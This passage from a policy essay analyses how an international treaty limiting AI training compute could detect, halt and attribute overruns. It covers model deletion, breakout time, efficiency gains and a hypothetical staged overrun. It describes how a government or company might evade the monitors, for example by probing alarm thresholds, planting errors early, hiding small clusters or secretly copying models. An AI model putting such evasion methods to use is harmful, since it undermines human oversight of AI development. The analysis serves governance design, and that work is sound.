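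The reference agreement contains parts of such a system, but each has a gap. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but a run can be too large without showing either. A government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, but one that disputes the inspectors' estimate can deny having discovered one. The technical body may also require chips that the Executive Council can switch off remotely when nobody can verify compliance. The accused government could block that decision in the Council, and could also veto a pause.

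The simplest repair to the draft would be to let either the American or the Chinese inspectors, who are already there, suspend their approval of a run for up to five days. An inspector might abuse this power to slow a rival's best laboratory, so the parties would need to cap the days any laboratory could lose each year.

The halt should be automatic when a training run could finish or cross the limit before the government's explanation is due. Most other incidents need a different first step.

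| Incident | First step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late declaration of a small run | Wait for a ruling | The run is still far below the Strict Threshold |
| Twenty linked chips at a university | Disconnect them and wait | A forbidden run would take years |
| Approved run close to the limit on 1,000 chips | Halt | It could cross within days |
| Large run without permission | Halt | Inspectors have not seen its code or data |
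| Disputed research method | Delay publication | Nobody can recall a published method |
| Suspicious run that has finished | Secure every known copy | There is nothing left to halt |

### Why deleting a model may not undo a breach

The obvious remedy for a finished run is to delete the model, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model with 10 billion parameters, a plausible size for a run near the limit, would take up only about 20 gigabytes, which someone could send over an ordinary office connection in under three minutes.

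During training, developers also routinely keep several working copies on different chips and save snapshots, known as checkpoints, throughout the run. A company can erase every copy that inspectors know about and still be unable to prove that there are no others. Barnett warns that even with tamper-proof logs, someone might reconstruct the settings from signals that the hardware leaks, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

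If somebody diverts a kilogram of plutonium from a plant, nuclear inspectors may discover the loss by careful weighing. AI inspectors can't detect a copied model in a similar way, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

Deleting a model works as a remedy only if inspectors control what leaves the building before anyone makes a secret copy. The draft forbids inspectors from carrying storage devices out of a training site, but its article on training has no such rule for the company's own staff. The Council's list of remedies includes taking chips but not deleting models. Negotiators could easily add both the staff rule and the deletion remedy.

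The technical body may also collect checkpoints from the runs it monitors. These would help investigators recognise a stolen copy later, but storing them would also create another place from which models could be stolen.

How much a surviving copy matters depends on what the model can do. Training a model to four percent over the Strict Threshold would take about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. A secret copy of such a model would therefore pose little danger, though it would be evidence of bad faith.

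A model that could cause a catastrophe, or do AI research well enough to produce such a model, would be far more serious. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments would have to start watching the small clusters that the reference agreement leaves alone. Barnett thinks they should at least monitor what the developer's chips are running and keep looking for leaks, though someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

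Saved models also let small amounts of training add up. The draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP per run but does not specify how many such runs a model may have. Ten runs could double the computation used to train a model already at the Strict Threshold. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse, but they would see the problem only if they kept a running total for every model.

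### Breakout time

Because a dangerous model may be impossible to take back, negotiators could choose limits according to how much warning they provide. The Iran deal's negotiators did this by aiming for a breakout time of at least a year, so that other governments could respond if Iran stopped complying.

A proposal that appeared shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. It would cap AI capabilities low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting at the cap would need two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

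The target warning time is longer than Iran's because the estimate would be much less reliable. Engineers could calculate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and its stock of uranium, and enriching one kilogram doesn't speed up the next. AI models help developers build their successors, so the later stages of development may go faster than the earlier ones. A limit designed to give three years of warning might give only one, which could still be enough, but a limit designed to give one year might give only four months.

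The proposal is difficult to carry out. Its author believed that leading developers, at their pace at the time, were only one to two years from fully self-improving AI. If so, negotiators would have to set the limit below what companies already had and order them to destroy some of their best models, and deletion is hard to verify. Negotiators could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing each developer fewer chips, which inspectors can at least count.

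Scher and colleagues considered going much further in that direction, by having governments dismantle the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against dismantling so that people could keep using existing AI, but their draft lets the Council cap annual chip production to stop a country from building up the means for a quick breakout.

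### How better methods shorten the warning

Breakout time can shrink even if the number of chips stays fixed, because training keeps becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 two years later. Intelligence agencies could probably find the larger cluster but might miss the smaller one.

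Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running openly available models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation developers needed to match a given test score between 2023 and 2025. It found a yearly gain of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging method, and predicted about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

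In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. It also warned that these estimates depend on very few models, and that drawing trend lines through them has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

The differences matter a great deal for small clusters. The table shows how much compute it would take, after two years of steady gains, to match a model that requires 10^24 FLOP today.

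| Yearly gain | Computation needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.5 days |

With tenfold gains, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could complete the run in 18 days, and its owner would not need approval.

Progress under an agreement would probably be slower than this. The estimates come from years when researchers worked freely, whereas the reference agreement restricts research on more efficient training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations that help more as runs get larger. In one of its comparisons, which Epoch AI describes, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run,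 and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, someone with 16 chips would gain less than the table suggests.

Unlike a pioneer, a cheat can train its model on the output of a stronger one, which often saves a lot of computation. Strong models from before the agreement would still be available for this.

With the Council's consent, the technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds permanently. The draft lets it test models trained within the limits to see whether those limits are still safe.

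An overrun can also be measured by how long ordinary efficiency gains would take to match it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, exceeding the limit by 4 percent equals about 13 days of ordinary progress for a laboratory, and exceeding it by 30 percent equals about three months. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the same overruns equal about six days and six weeks.

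### An invented incident, from signal to response

In a hypothetical case, a company has permission to train a model for 26 days on 1,000 H100s in its declared data centre, and has declared a total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. On the last day, monitoring of power use and traffic between chips gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with a margin of error of 30 percent. The true total could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run may have been legal.

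The chance of a reading this high depends heavily on what "margin of error" means. If 95 percent of estimates fall within 30 percent of the true figure, a run of 9 × 10^23 would produce a reading this high about once in 650 times. If only two-thirds of estimates fall within that range, it would happen about once in 14.

Suppose first that the company made an honest accounting mistake. It performed 5 × 10^23 operations with 16-bit numbers and 8 × 10^23 with 8-bit numbers, and counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which gave the 9 × 10^23 it declared. But the draft requires developers to count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, and the actual number was 1.3 × 10^24. The run still finished on schedule because the chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

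Suppose instead that the company's government told it to make exactly this mistake. The government wants to learn how large an overrun must be before the inspectors notice it, how quickly they will notice and what the other side will do.

The signal is the same in both versions, and it comes late. The monitors wait until a run appears to be 30 percent over the limit, to avoid accusing laboratories just below it. This run performed about 5 × 10^22 operations a day, so it crossed the limit on day 20 and set off the alarm on day 26. If the monitors had instead compared each day's total with the company's declared schedule, they would have seen a gap of 44 percent in the first week, when an honest company could still have corrected its arithmetic without breaking any limit.

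The inspectors report the reading to both governments and the technical body within an hour, and a provisional halt begins automatically. Because training is almost over, the halt is mainly meant to keep anyone from moving the model out of the building. An honest company would probably stop at once, though it might take a few hours if its managers called their lawyers first. A government running a test might also cooperate perfectly, since it wants to watch the procedure. A short delay is therefore weak evidence of anything. Network logs of someone sending 20 gigabytes to an outside address after the alarm would be much stronger evidence.

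Attribution is the stage most likely to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate violation. The inspectors already know who carried out the run and where, so they can concentrate on intent and the government's role. They can use the code and FLOP estimate that the company submitted before the run to check when the counting error first appeared. An honest company would probably have made the same error in earlier declarations, including for runs so small that it made no difference. An error that first appeared in this run, or in code changed after the inspectors approved it, would look much more suspicious.

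Suppose inspectors initially see a 10 percent chance that the overrun was a deliberate test. If they find the same error in old declarations, which they would expect in 80 percent of honest cases and 20 percent of staged ones, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If they instead find that a copy left the building after the alarm, which they would expect in 2 percent of honest cases and 40 percent of staged ones, the chance rises to about 69 percent. Even then, the company might have been protecting its investment without government instructions.

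A patient government could defeat the first check by planting the error a year in advance. If it also kept the model in the building and nobody talked, inspectors might never tell a deliberate test from an honest mistake.

The technical body can still find that the run exceeded the Strict Threshold and that the company's count was wrong, while leaving open whether anyone intended this. The logs record how many operations of each kind the chips performed, and inspectors can re-run a sample of the computation to confirm the counts, so most of the 30 percent uncertainty disappears.

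The first response can also be the same in both versions. The company goes back to its last checkpoint from before day 20, deletes everything later and recounts its other runs. It loses about six days of work, worth roughly $360,000 in chip time, and accepts six months of extra monitoring. An honest company can tolerate this. A government running a test also loses the model, but it keeps what it learned about the alarm. Inspectors could make that information less useful by varying the alarm level from run to run and not revealing which sensor raised the alarm.

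The technical body should then explain the counting rule to every operator. If another lab in the same country makes the same error a few months later, ignorance will no longer be a good excuse. If the deleted model turns up in a government lab, the explanation is no longer credible, and the other side has grounds for a much harsher response.

### Whether AI leaves room for tolerance

In this example, the inspectors tolerated some uncertainty about what the government had intended, and there is a serious argument that they shouldn't. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once." Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after they have passed it. If any overrun might produce a dangerous model, forgiving even a small one could have very serious consequences.

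But an agreement that ended at the first apparent breach would not last long. In the earlier example of 830 monitored facilities, there were about 100 false alarms a year. Even if investigators dismissed 99 percent of them, about one a year would still be taken for a breach, so the agreement would last about a year on average. Its collapse would restart the race it was meant to prevent, which gives people worried about dangerous models good reason to worry about false alarms too.

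A demand for perfect compliance would also help people who never wanted an agreement. Daley gives an example from the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban. A country could in principle muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The usefulness of this method depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of the ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Critics of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run.

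Governments can be strict about stopping a run and still be lenient about punishing it. A mistaken halt does little harm, and a halt does not depend on anyone's guilt, so it makes sense to halt an urgent run on fairly weak evidence. Sanctions and withdrawal should wait for stronger evidence. The strict view is more convincing for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, where no inspector can order a halt and a single run might be enough to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. Nobody assembles a cluster that size by accident, so treating it as a serious violation is less likely to punish an honest mistake.

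How much leniency is safe also depends on how far the threshold is below the level of real danger. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to provide "breathing room". But even if every laboratory complied, a tenfold safety margin would disappear in about two years at threefold gains a year, and in one year at tenfold gains. Leaving the threshold unchanged for two years would be more dangerous than forgiving a four-percent overrun.
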